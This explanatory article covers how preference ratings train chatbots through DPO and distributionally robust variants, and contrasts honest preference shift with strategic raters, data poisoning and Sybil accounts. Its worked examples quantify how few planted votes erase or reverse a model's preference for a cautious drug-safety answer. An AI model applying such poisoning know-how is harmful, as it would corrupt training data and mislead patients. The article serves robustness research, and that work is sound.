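# Why robustness to natural preference shift does not protect against strategic raters

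## How ratings train a model, and five ways they can mislead it

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions. A rater reads a question and two answers and marks the better one. Many thousands of these comparisons make up the preference data, and training on them makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters pick. Public leaderboards use similar votes to rank finished models, and some social media platforms use ratings to decide which fact-checking notes to display.

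Even honest ratings can mislead a model, because the people who supplied them may want different things from a chatbot than the people who later use it. This difference is called natural preference shift, and several training methods guard against it. Ratings can also mislead because someone intends them to. A rater may misreport on purpose, a group may agree on what to report, or one person may run fifty accounts. Methods that protect against honest differences mostly do not protect against false reports, because their guarantees start from the collected ratings, which the false reports have already distorted.

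### From comparisons to a trained model

A patient might ask a medical chatbot whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with a blood thinner. The model produces two answers, one advising the patient to ask a pharmacist first and one assuring them that the combination is fine, and a rater picks between them. Comparing two answers at a time is the most common arrangement, according to *RewardBench* (2024), a test suite for models that score answers. Some projects also let raters declare a tie or mark how strong their preference is, and others ask them to rank four or more answers.

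A pick is not yet something a computer can optimise. Researchers therefore suppose that each answer has a hidden score, the reward, and that raters tend to choose the answer with the higher one. The usual way to make "tend to" precise is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it like this:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

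Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r^*$ is the hidden reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater picks the first answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks each answer half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time.

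Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from picks. If 100 raters compare the two answers about the supplement and 73 choose the cautious one, the reward gap that makes this outcome most likely is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. Training fits a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to all questions at once by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater picked and $y_l$ is the one the rater passed over. This average weights every record equally, regardless of who supplied it or why.

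In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a further stage trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the separate reward model. They worked out on paper what the best chatbot for the RLHF objective looks like: it gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of new probability over old, plus a term that depends only on the question. Since Bradley–Terry looks only at differences between rewards, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

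$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability in the original model. The score $s(y)$ is positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all records. Training raises the probability of the picked answer from its starting value and lowers that of the rejected answer. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes DPO as one of the most widely used methods of its kind. DPO matches RLHF only under certain conditions, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) examines.

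Under this loss, a record gets more weight the further the model's prediction is from its label. This is sensible when the labels are honest, because training then focuses on the pairs the model gets wrong. But it also gives a false label more weight when the model is already right. Suppose the model correctly scores the cautious answer 2 points higher than the reassuring one. A true label on that pair gets a weight of 0.12 and a flipped label gets 0.88, so the flipped label has about seven times as much influence on the update.

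### Five sources of misleading ratings

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot collects 10,000 comparisons from 200 raters, 50 from each, and 100 of those comparisons concern the supplement and the blood thinner. At least five things can make these records misleading. In the table, "learning rule" means the whole procedure that turns ratings into a model.

| Source | Who chooses the error | Does it depend on the learning rule? | How much of the data it touches |
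|---|---|---|---|
| Natural preference shift | Nobody | No | Possibly all of it, though every record is honest |
| Random label noise | Chance | No | Any share, at random places |
| One strategic rater | The rater | Yes, as far as the rater understands the rule | That rater's own records, here 50 in 10,000 |
| Poisoning | An attacker with access to the data | Yes, and often on the other records too | Up to a fraction ε |
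| Coordinated raters or Sybil accounts | A group, or one actor behind many accounts | Yes, including any check that compares raters | The accounts' combined records, which grow with every new account |

**Natural shift.** The 200 raters are medical students in one city who like short answers with the proper drug names. The chatbot's users are mostly older patients with several prescriptions, who want a plain explanation and a number to call. The students made no mistakes, and a second round of ratings from them would only confirm the first. Differences in topic or time can cause the same mismatch, for instance when the ratings come from questions about colds and the users ask about cancer.

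**Random noise.** A tired student sometimes clicks the wrong button. If one click in ten is wrong, regardless of which answer is better, the 73 picks for the cautious answer fall to about 68 on average. The cautious answer still leads, and would at any error rate below one half, given enough ratings. Someone who chooses which records to flip can do more damage with the same number of errors. Ten flips, all taken from the 73, leave 63. Flipping 24 leaves 49 against 51, which makes the fitted reward favour the dangerous answer after changing only 0.24% of the dataset.

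Researchers disagree about what counts as noise. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) lists human subjectivity among the sources of noise in preference data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned voting and auction rules, treats differences between raters as part of what the model ought to learn. The second view seems right for the medical chatbot, at least where patients differ in how much detail they want, because a minority taste, unlike a wrong click, carries information about what someone wants.

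**One strategic rater.** One of the students owns shares in the company that makes the supplement and always picks the reassuring answer, whatever the textbook has taught them. Raters can also be strategic without ill will. One who mildly prefers brief answers may mark them as vastly better to offset colleagues who like long ones. An and Du describe preference training as a hidden election. They report that the standard loss combines disagreeing raters' preferences roughly as a Borda count would, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rank. Raters who understand this can influence the result through the labels they give and the comparisons they supply. A strategyproof rule, under which no single participant gains by misreporting, would remove the incentive to do so, but the usual training losses are not strategyproof.

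**Poisoning.** The attacker may never have worked as a rater, and could instead be a contractor who stores the files. Mandal and colleagues describe a version for preference data in which the attacker inspects all $N$ comparisons and then changes up to $\varepsilon N$ of them however they like, including both the items compared and the labels. For the chatbot, the contractor could add the supplement's brand name to several hundred winning answers without changing any labels.

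**Coordinated raters and Sybil accounts.** The supplement's maker pays ten of the raters, or opens ten accounts and poses as ten people. Together they supply 500 records, or 5% of the data. If they can choose which questions to rate, they can outvote everyone else on the one that matters to them. Capping each rater's influence does little, because the cap applies to each account separately. Trusting raters who agree with one another may even help the attacker, since the ten accounts agree perfectly. Crowdsourcing platforms have faced this problem for years and have their own defences.

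These categories overlap. A lone strategic rater is a poisoner with a very small ε, and fake accounts are one way to poison the data. The distinctions are still useful because the defences differ. Some drop suspicious records, while others remove an individual rater's incentive to lie. Against a crowd of fake accounts, establishing how many real people are behind them may matter more.

### Honest data and a different future, or false data and an honest target

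The deepest divide in the table runs between natural shift and deliberate manipulation. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, a review that compares two traditions in statistics, locate it in time. Data come first, then a decision (here, training the model), then use. Write $P^*$ for the honest preferences of the population that the developer sampled, $\bar P$ for the preferences in the data as collected, and $\tilde P$ for those the model meets in use. Then:

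$$\text{natural shift: } \bar P = P^*,\ \tilde P \neq P^* \qquad\qquad \text{manipulation: } \bar P \neq P^*,\ \tilde P = P^*$$

Under natural preference shift, raters report their preferences honestly, but future preferences differ from those in the training data. Strategic raters instead submit false ratings, and the target is to recover what honest ratings would have shown.

A developer who faces natural shift can start from the records and ask how far future data might differ from them. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does this by training for the worst case among data distributions near the observed one. When raters manipulate their ratings, the developer has to doubt the records themselves and ask what the honest data could have been. Blanchet and colleagues call DRO pessimistic and the repair of tainted data optimistic. Repair can be optimistic because the adversary has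 already acted, and the statistician can use the records to respond.

Shift occurs after training and contamination occurs before it, whether or not anyone intends harm. Blanchet and colleagues therefore count an attacker who manipulates a finished model's inputs as a source of shift. Careless transcription before training is contamination, even though nobody meant any harm. Describing a training method as "adversarial" therefore tells readers little about which problem it addresses unless they know when the adversary acts.

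The two problems can also occur together. The medical students may be a poor match for the patients while the supplement maker is paying ten of them. An and Du list the two separately among eighteen open problems. For auctions whose rules a computer learns from past bids, one entry is a shifting population of bidders, and another is bidders who manipulate today's bids to influence tomorrow's rules.

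### How much false data an estimate can bear

The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of the data that an adversary controls and can set to any value. How much damage a given ε can do depends on the estimate used. Suppose five raters say that a patient with a cough should wait 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 days before seeing a doctor. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 21. If one rater changes the 24 to 2,400, the mean jumps to about 496 days, while the median is still 21. With two false entries, the median stays within the range of the honest numbers, but three false entries can move it to any value.

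The breakdown point measures this as the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of $n$ numbers it is $1/n$, so one bad entry is enough however long the list. For the median it is three in five here, and it approaches one half as the list grows. A single preference label cannot be an extreme value like 2,400, since a rater can only pick one answer or the other. The nearest equivalent for a pair of answers is the number of flips needed to reverse the majority, which was 24 out of 100 for the supplement.

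Statisticians usually describe the adversary with a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

$$\bar P = (1-\varepsilon)\,P^* + \varepsilon H$$

In Huber's model, each record comes from the honest population with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise from a distribution $H$ that the adversary chooses. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) states that the adversary may tailor $H$ to the learning algorithm. But Huber's adversary can only add bad records, without seeing the good ones. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, focuses on a harsher model, strong contamination, in which the adversary reads the finished dataset and then replaces any records up to the fraction $\varepsilon$. Mandal and colleagues call their assumption Huber contamination, but the name can mislead, because an attacker who inspects the comparisons and rewrites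 whichever ones they like has the powers that Kamath assigns to the strong model. For a chatbot developer, strangers who sign up as raters are more like Huber's adversary, while a contractor who has the data file is more like the strong one.

Collecting more ratings at the same ε does not solve the problem. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, note that some error in recovering the honest distribution typically remains even with unlimited data. Kamath bounds the error of the median for bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1. Up to constant factors, it is at most $1/\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon$. With 10,000 records and 5% contamination, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.05. With a million records, the first term falls to 0.001, but the second is still 0.05.

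The leftover error comes from missing information, so a better algorithm would not remove it. If 60 of 100 records favour the cautious answer and up to ten may be false, the honest count could be anything from 50 to 70, and nothing in the records can narrow that range. The developer also has to choose the figure of ten. Kamath notes that an algorithm usually doesn't need to know the exact fraction of false records, but its guarantee holds only while the true fraction stays below some limit. Where anyone can open another account, keeping the fraction below that limit depends on the checks on who signs up.

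## Training for shifted preferences: Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO

Plain DPO minimises the average loss over the medical students' records, so the resulting chatbot may serve older patients poorly. DRO replaces that average with the worst average in a neighbourhood of the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P:\ D(P,\bar P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is one record (a question, two answers and a label), $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the DPO loss on that record for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\bar P$ is the distribution of the collected data. $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and the radius $\rho$ limits how far the worst-case distribution can be from $\bar P$. The distributions within this radius make up the ambiguity set.

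Suppose 90% of the records concern colds, where the model's average loss is 0.2, and 10% concern cancer, where it is 1.5. The plain average is 0.33. If the ambiguity set lets the cancer share rise to 20%, the worst-case average is 0.46, and each cancer record counts twice as much in training. The "adversary" that papers on DRO often mention is only this maximisation step.

### What each distance allows to change

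Total variation measures the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Raising the share of cancer questions from 10% to 20% gives a total-variation distance of 0.1, no matter how similar the two kinds of question are.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence adds up $P(z)\log(P(z)/\bar P(z))$ over all records and gives about 0.044 for the same change. Because the formula divides by the original probability, the divergence is infinite if $P$ includes a record that $\bar P$ never produces. A KL set can therefore contain distributions in which rare records become common, but none that include a question about a drug nobody asked about.

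A Wasserstein set can include records that don't appear in the data. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares the Wasserstein distance to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another, which depends on how much sand has to move and how far. A "ground cost" defines how far apart any two records are. If two painkillers are close under this cost, the set can include a question about the second even though the data only mention the first.

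Somebody has to choose that cost, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that it may not match what people regard as similar. It also stresses that the kind of ambiguity set, as well as its radius, determines which shifts the model can withstand. If patients ask the same questions as students but prefer different answers, a set that only lets the mix of topics vary won't help the patients.

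### WDPO and KLDPO, step by step

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) builds two versions of DPO on this objective, WDPO with a Wasserstein ambiguity set and KLDPO with a KL set. Both assume that each record arises in three steps. A question is drawn from a fixed distribution, the starting model writes two answers independently, and a rater picks one with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. These steps define one distribution over whole records, and the ambiguity set contains the distributions close to it, so in principle the questions, the answers and the labels can all shift.

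A developer has samples from the central distribution and none from the others in the set, so both methods approximate the maximisation. For KLDPO the worst case has a known form. It keeps the same records and gives record $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, a weight

$$w_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}$$

Each training step computes the losses, turns them into weights, and updates the model on the weighted loss. The developer sets the temperature $\tau$ instead of the radius, and a smaller $\tau$ corresponds to a larger radius. With $\tau = 0.1$, a record with a loss of 0.3 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.2. With $\tau = 0.005$, a value that Xu and colleagues used for their larger models, the ratio is almost 500 million, so the few records that the model fits worst would dominate the update.

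WDPO changes the loss in a different way. For small radii, the Wasserstein problem is nearly the same as adding a penalty to the ordinary average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i;\theta)\;+\;\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\|^2}$$

The gradient $\nabla_z \ell$ measures how fast the loss changes as the record changes. Penalising it favours models whose loss stays nearly level around each training record, so that a slightly different question from a patient doesn't produce a much worse result. Computing this second gradient takes a lot of computation, and Xu and colleagues ran only KLDPO on their largest model, which had 8 billion parameters.

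The result that justifies the penalty applies when the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records. Such a radius suits sampling error, which also shrinks as $n$ grows. But the gap between students and patients stays the same however many students the developer recruits, so it calls for a fixed radius. With a fixed radius, the penalty is still a sensible regulariser, but the theory no longer shows that it solves the Wasserstein problem.

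The formal guarantee concerns the exact problem. Let $\theta^{W}_n$ be the WDPO solution from $n$ records and $\theta^{W}$ the solution with unlimited records from the same source. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{distance between } \theta^{W}_n \text{ and } \theta^{W}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{K}{\gamma\lambda}}\;\Big(\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}$$

where $K$ bounds the size of the loss, $\gamma$ measures its curvature, and $\lambda$ measures how well the data cover the possible differences between answers. The proof needs two assumptions. The first is a log-linear model, in which a fixed list of features describes each answer and the answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of those features. Language models are not of this form, although Xu and colleagues expect the analysis to extend to sufficiently smooth neural networks. The second is coverage: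 under every distribution in the ambiguity set, the paired answers must differ in enough ways to determine all the weights. If the two answers never differ in tone, for example, no number of ratings can reveal which tone people prefer.

Robustness also slows learning, at least in the proofs. With $n$ ratings, the bound on the parameter error shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ for both WDPO and KLDPO, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for plain DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as many ratings instead of four. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

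### Tests with simulated raters

Xu and colleagues first tested the methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained a classifier to score texts for emotions and generated preference labels from a mixture of the "fear" and "anger" scores that mostly favoured fear. They evaluated the models on mixtures that increasingly favoured anger. Plain DPO did best when the evaluation mixture matched the training mixture, but got steadily worse as the two diverged. The performance of WDPO and KLDPO stayed roughly constant, and both did better than DPO under the shift.

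In a second experiment, the labels came from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers separately for qualities such as honesty and coherence. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an equal mixture of two qualities at a time and tested it on five scores, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

A third experiment produced larger changes that are harder to interpret. The researchers trained Llama models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers reasoning and instruction following. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KLDPO with $\tau = 0.005$ raised the instruction-following score from 62% to 72% and the mathematics score from 3% to 24%, while the score for multistep reasoning fell from 44% to 34%. A mathematics score of 3% is a weak baseline. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained a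 model of the same type and size with plain DPO on other preference data and measured 75.4% on instruction following and 19.5% on mathematics. Much of KLDPO's apparent gain may therefore come from avoiding a training run that went badly. That is useful, but we can learn little from it about differences between groups of people.

All three experiments use computed scores in place of human raters, which lets researchers control the size of the shift exactly. It also makes the shift much simpler than the one between medical students and patients, who may differ in vocabulary, worries and patience all at once.

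### Choosing the radius and limiting what can shift

The choice of radius determines how much weight training can put on a few records. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applies total-variation sets to both stages of RLHF and to DPO. (Mandal's work with other colleagues on corrupted preference data addresses a different problem.) The algorithm takes a small batch of records, finds the weights within distance $\rho$ of equal weighting that make the batch loss largest, and updates the model with those weights. In a batch of ten, each record starts with a weight of 0.1. At $\rho = 0.2$, the two records with the lowest losses drop to zero and the record with the highest loss rises to 0.3. At $\rho = 1$, the record with the highest loss can take all the weight.

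The reward models were trained on 400,000 comparisons and evaluated on RewardBench. The ordinary model averaged 72.3%. The robust version reached 72.9% at $\rho = 0.2$, a gain about as large as the standard errors, then fell to 61.0% at $\rho = 0.4$ and 46.4% at $\rho = 1$. At the best radius, the reasoning score rose from 66.8% to 71.4%, but the score on harder chat questions fell from 45.0% to 42.5%.

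The DPO version tolerated larger radii. On MT Bench, a set of conversations not used in training, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% at $\rho = 0.4$. But accuracy on held-out data from the training source also rose, from 60.9% to 62.2%, so some of the benefit is probably unrelated to shift.

One reason why large radii hurt is that they prepare the model for combinations that will never occur. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a set over whole records lets the worst case put weight on very unlikely questions and answers. Developers usually control where questions and answers come from, they argue, whereas human judgement stays uncertain however much data anyone collects. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets only the label vary. If a share $q$ of raters picked the first answer, the worst-case share $p$ must satisfy

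$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho$$

which is a limit on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. The solution is $q$ plus or minus $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, cut off at 0 and 1, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the supplement question, where 73 of 100 raters chose the cautious answer, a radius of 0.1 lowers the support that a model leaning towards caution can count on from 73% to 59%. The adjustment is largest when raters are divided and disappears when they are unanimous. It also disappears when each pair has a single rating, because $q$ is then 0 or 1, and DPO-PRO becomes plain DPO unless the developer softens the labels by hand.

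Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, using a reward model to judge how often the trained model beat a reference answer. Without noise, DPO-PRO at its smallest radius won 32.6% of comparisons and plain DPO won 29.8%. With 30% of the preferences reversed, plain DPO was slightly ahead, at 28.2% against 27.8%. With 60% reversed, DPO-PRO at its largest radius led by 24.1% to 21.8%. But that radius won only 27.2% on clean labels, so a developer who chooses it in expectation of heavy noise gets a worse model than plain DPO would give if the labels turn out to be clean.

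*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) limits the set in another way, by applying KL and chi-squared sets to spans of tokens within an answer. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The paper tests the method on mathematics and coding under shift.

### TPO: separate limits for groups, questions and labels

A single radius for whole records combines very different changes into one quantity. The users may include more old people than the raters did, word their questions differently, or disagree with the raters about which answer is better. Jian and Yang's method, TPO, gives each of these changes its own ambiguity set and radius.

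**Labels.** Take a pair with one recorded choice, and let $M$ be the model's margin, $\beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]$ in the notation of the DPO loss. The plain loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, which keeps falling as $M$ grows. However confident the model already is in the chosen answer, plain DPO rewards it for becoming more so. TPO supposes instead that up to a share $\rho$ of the label's probability could belong to the other answer. If the share is $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is

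$$(1-\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-M})+\varepsilon\log(1+e^{M})\;=\;\log(1+e^{-M})+\varepsilon M$$

because $\log(1+e^{M})-\log(1+e^{-M})=M$. When the margin is positive, the worst case is the full share, $\varepsilon=\rho$. When it is negative, the model already disagrees with the label, and the worst case leaves the label alone. The robust loss is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{-M})+\rho\,\max(M,0)$$

The second term is a penalty that grows in a straight line, while the benefit of a larger margin fades. For positive $M$ the slope of the loss is $\rho-1/(1+e^{M})$, which is zero at

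$$M^\star=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},\qquad 0<\rho<\tfrac12$$

At this margin, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen answer a probability of $1-\rho$. The training target is therefore 95% confidence and a margin of about 2.9 for a label radius of 0.05, and 80% confidence and a margin of about 1.4 for a radius of 0.2. When $\rho \geq \tfrac12$, the best margin is zero, because the label could then favor either answer and the safest model assigns both equal probability.

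A language model represents each question as a list of numbers called an embedding. TPO moves the embedding, within a small radius, in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the result with the same two answers. This change stands in for rewording the question, although Jian and Yang acknowledge that it may not capture every way real questions vary.

TPO divides the records into groups and gives extra weight to those with high loss. After each batch, it multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size, rescales the weights to add up to one, and moves them back within a set total-variation distance of the original shares. If patients supplied 10% of the records and that distance were 0.2, their weight could rise to 30% while the model served them badly. This is a bounded form of worst-group training, an existing method that minimises the loss of the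 worst-off group and, as a side effect, gives groups a reason to overstate their dissatisfaction. Jian and Yang's error bound shrinks as the smallest group grows, at the same slow $n^{-1/4}$ rate as before, up to logarithmic factors, so a small group weakens the guarantee.

### The Emotion benchmark

Jian and Yang built their shift tests from the same collection of emotional texts that Xu and colleagues used. For each prompt, they sampled eight continuations, scored them with a weight of 80% on fear and 20% on anger, and paired the highest-scoring continuation with the lowest. They then sorted the pairs into six groups by similarity. The largest group supplied 40% of the training pairs and the smallest 3%.

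Three tests then changed one thing each. One made the six groups equally common, another replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, and the third reversed the weights on fear and anger. A fourth combined all three changes. The table gives average accuracy, the percentage of cases in which the trained model preferred the better-scoring continuation.

| Test | Qwen2.5-0.5B: DPO | WDPO | TPO | LLaMA-3.2-1B: DPO | WDPO | TPO |
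|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.87 | 84.87 | 86.95 | 88.75 | 87.53 | 90.57 |
| Group shares | 81.80 | 82.72 | 84.61 | 88.23 | 87.24 | 89.11 |
| Prompts | 83.17 | 85.08 | 85.47 | 87.81 | 87.78 | 89.14 |
| Labels | 82.93 | 84.01 | 85.44 | 86.91 | 85.28 | 88.25 |
| All three | 82.60 | 84.21 | 85.25 | 87.44 | 86.71 | 88.31 |

On the smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results match the theory. WDPO scores two points lower than DPO without a shift and one or two points higher with one. With all three shifts combined, DPO scored 82.60%, WDPO 84.21% and TPO 85.25%. Accuracy in the worst-off group rose in the same order, from 76.40% to 78.76% and 79.94%.

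On LLaMA-3.2-1B, however, WDPO scored below plain DPO in every row. Under the combined shift, it scored 86.71% against DPO's 87.44%, a gap smaller than WDPO's standard deviation of 1.31 points over three training runs. That gap doesn't show that WDPO does harm, but it doesn't suggest a benefit either. TPO scored highest on both models. Its average lead over DPO across the four shifts was 2.6 points on the smaller Qwen model and 1.1 on LLaMA-3.2-1B, rising to 4.0 and 5.2 on their 3-billion-parameter versions.

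These shifts were mild. When fear and anger swapped weights, even plain DPO lost only about four points on Qwen and under two on LLaMA, so a robust method had little room to help. The three parts of TPO also did not match the three shifts as neatly as the design suggests. When Jian and Yang switched on one part at a time on Qwen, the version that only nudged prompts reached 85.02% under the label shift, while the version built for labels reached 83.28%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from smoother training in general.

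The researchers chose the radii by accuracy on validation data without any shift. A real developer would be in the same position, since the ratings from medical students can't reveal how far away the patients are. (Jian and Yang also tried TPO on deliberately flipped labels, which is a separate test from these.)

### What the guarantee promises

For a trained model $\theta$ and any distribution $\tilde P$ that it meets in use, the definition of the worst case gives

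$$D(\tilde P,\bar P)\le\rho\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\tilde P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]\ \le\ \max_{P:\,D(P,\bar P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Suppose the developer recruited one patient for every nine students, the distribution of records within each group stays the same, and the total-variation radius is 0.2. If patients make up 25% of users, the distance is at most 0.15 and the bound applies. If they make up 90%, the distance could be as large as 0.8 and the bound may not apply. Enlarging the radius to 0.8 would make the bound apply again, but with that radius the robust reward model of Mandal and colleagues scored 54.1% on RewardBench, against 72.3% without robustness.

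The bound can also hold for a model that is of little use. If the ambiguity set is wide enough to include people who want opposite answers to the same question, the best worst-case loss on that question is $\log 2$, which a model achieves by favoring neither answer. Under the assumptions of the finite-sample theorems, enough records bring the trained parameters close to those the developer would get from unlimited data from the same source.

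The guarantee is relative to $\bar P$, the distribution that generated the training data. When every rater is honest, $\bar P$ equals the honest preferences $P^*$, so the guarantee bounds the average loss for every population within distance $\rho$ of $P^*$.

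## What worst-case training does with planted ratings

When some ratings are false, the collected distribution $\bar P$ differs from the honest one, $P^*$. DRO still draws its ambiguity set around $\bar P$, the only distribution the developer has, so the false ratings shift the set too. If the supplement maker's accounts make the cautious answer look less popular than it is, the set shifts towards populations that dislike caution and may no longer contain $P^*$.

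A wider set can bring them back in. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\tilde P,\bar P)\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(\tilde P,P^*)+\mathrm{TV}(P^*,\bar P)$$

Under Huber's model the last term is at most $\varepsilon$. A developer who wants to cover an honest shift of 0.10 and fears 5% false records can therefore restore the guarantee by setting the radius to 0.15. A KL set can also be widened, because Huber's adversary adds false records without removing honest ones, which keeps the divergence of $P^*$ from $\bar P$ to at most $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.05 at 5%. A Wasserstein set is harder to widen. If 5% of the records sit 1,000 units from the honest ones, the distance is about 50, and a set that wide would include almost any population.

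Widening the set has a price, though, because the worst population in it is often one in which the false records count for more.

### Eighty honest votes and twenty planted ones

Suppose a question has a cautious answer, A, and a reassuring one, B. The model assigns probability $p$ to A winning a comparison. Its loss is $-\ln p$ on a vote for A and $-\ln(1-p)$ on a vote for B, which is the log loss used in Bradley–Terry training. A total-variation radius of 0.10 lets the share of votes for A vary by up to ten percentage points in either direction.

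Suppose every vote is honest, and 70% of the medical students prefer A but only 60% of the patients do. Plain training fits $p = 0.70$. The ambiguity set runs from 60% to 80%, and a model that leans towards A does worst at 60%, so DRO fits $p = 0.60$. Among the patients, the average losses are

$$-0.6\ln 0.70-0.4\ln 0.30=0.696 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.6\ln 0.60-0.4\ln 0.40=0.673$$

DRO wins, and no other value of $p$ would do better, because the shift happened to match the radius.

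Now suppose that students and patients agree, with 70% of each group preferring A, but the supplement maker runs some of the accounts. Eighty honest raters cast 56 votes for A and 24 for B, and twenty planted accounts all vote for B. A therefore gets 56% of the votes, and plain training fits $p = 0.56$. The DRO set runs from 46% to 66%, which includes an even split, so the model with the lowest worst-case loss predicts $p = 0.50$. Measured against the true 70%, the plain model's loss is 0.652 and the robust model's is 0.693. The best possible loss is 0.611, so DRO doubles the excess loss from 0.041 to 0.082.

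It also makes the learner's preference for A easier to erase. The supplement maker needs 32 planted votes to leave the plain learner indifferent, at 56 votes against 56. With DRO, 14 are enough, because the learner becomes indifferent once A's observed share falls to 60%. DRO does offer some protection against reversing the preference, which takes 61 planted votes instead of 33 because the learner doesn't prefer B until A's share drops below 40%. But for a drug interaction, erasing the preference is bad enough, since a chatbot with no preference for caution may recommend the combination as readily as warn against it.

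With a larger radius, DRO's guarantee holds, but the learner is still indifferent. The true share is 14 points from the observed one, so a radius of 0.14 gives a set from 42% to 70%, which contains the true share. The guaranteed loss is then 0.693, the same as always predicting 50% without any data.

The defender has a stronger argument when the attackers vote the other way. If the twenty accounts had voted for A, the data would show 76%, plain training would overshoot, and DRO's fit of 0.66 would have the lower loss, 0.615 against 0.620. Pulling every estimate towards one half helps against attackers who exaggerate the majority view. But it helps attackers who side with the minority, and attackers can choose their side.

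### Why planted records attract weight

With thousands of questions, DRO also gives extra weight to individual records with high loss, and planted labels tend to be among them because they contradict the honest records. If the model scores the cautious answer higher by a margin $M$, the loss on a flipped label exceeds the loss on a true one by exactly $M$. The exponential weights in KLDPO therefore give a flipped label $e^{M/\tau}$ times the weight of a true label on the same pair, which is 7.4 times at a margin of 2 and a temperature of 1. Plain DPO already gives flipped labels more weight by the same factor, so the combined ratio is about 55.

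Robust statistics does the opposite. It limits the influence of such records, as the median does, or drops them, as trimming does. Both methods lose some information from unusual but honest records, which DRO is designed to protect.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* how much this matters on real data. After finding DRO inaccurate and unstable on several tasks, they looked for the cause using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training records. They trained a small neural network in three ways, minimizing the average loss, minimizing the average loss on the worst-fitting share of the data (a form of DRO called conditional value at risk, or CVaR), and using DRO with a chi-squared set. They measured accuracy overall and in the worst-off of four overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

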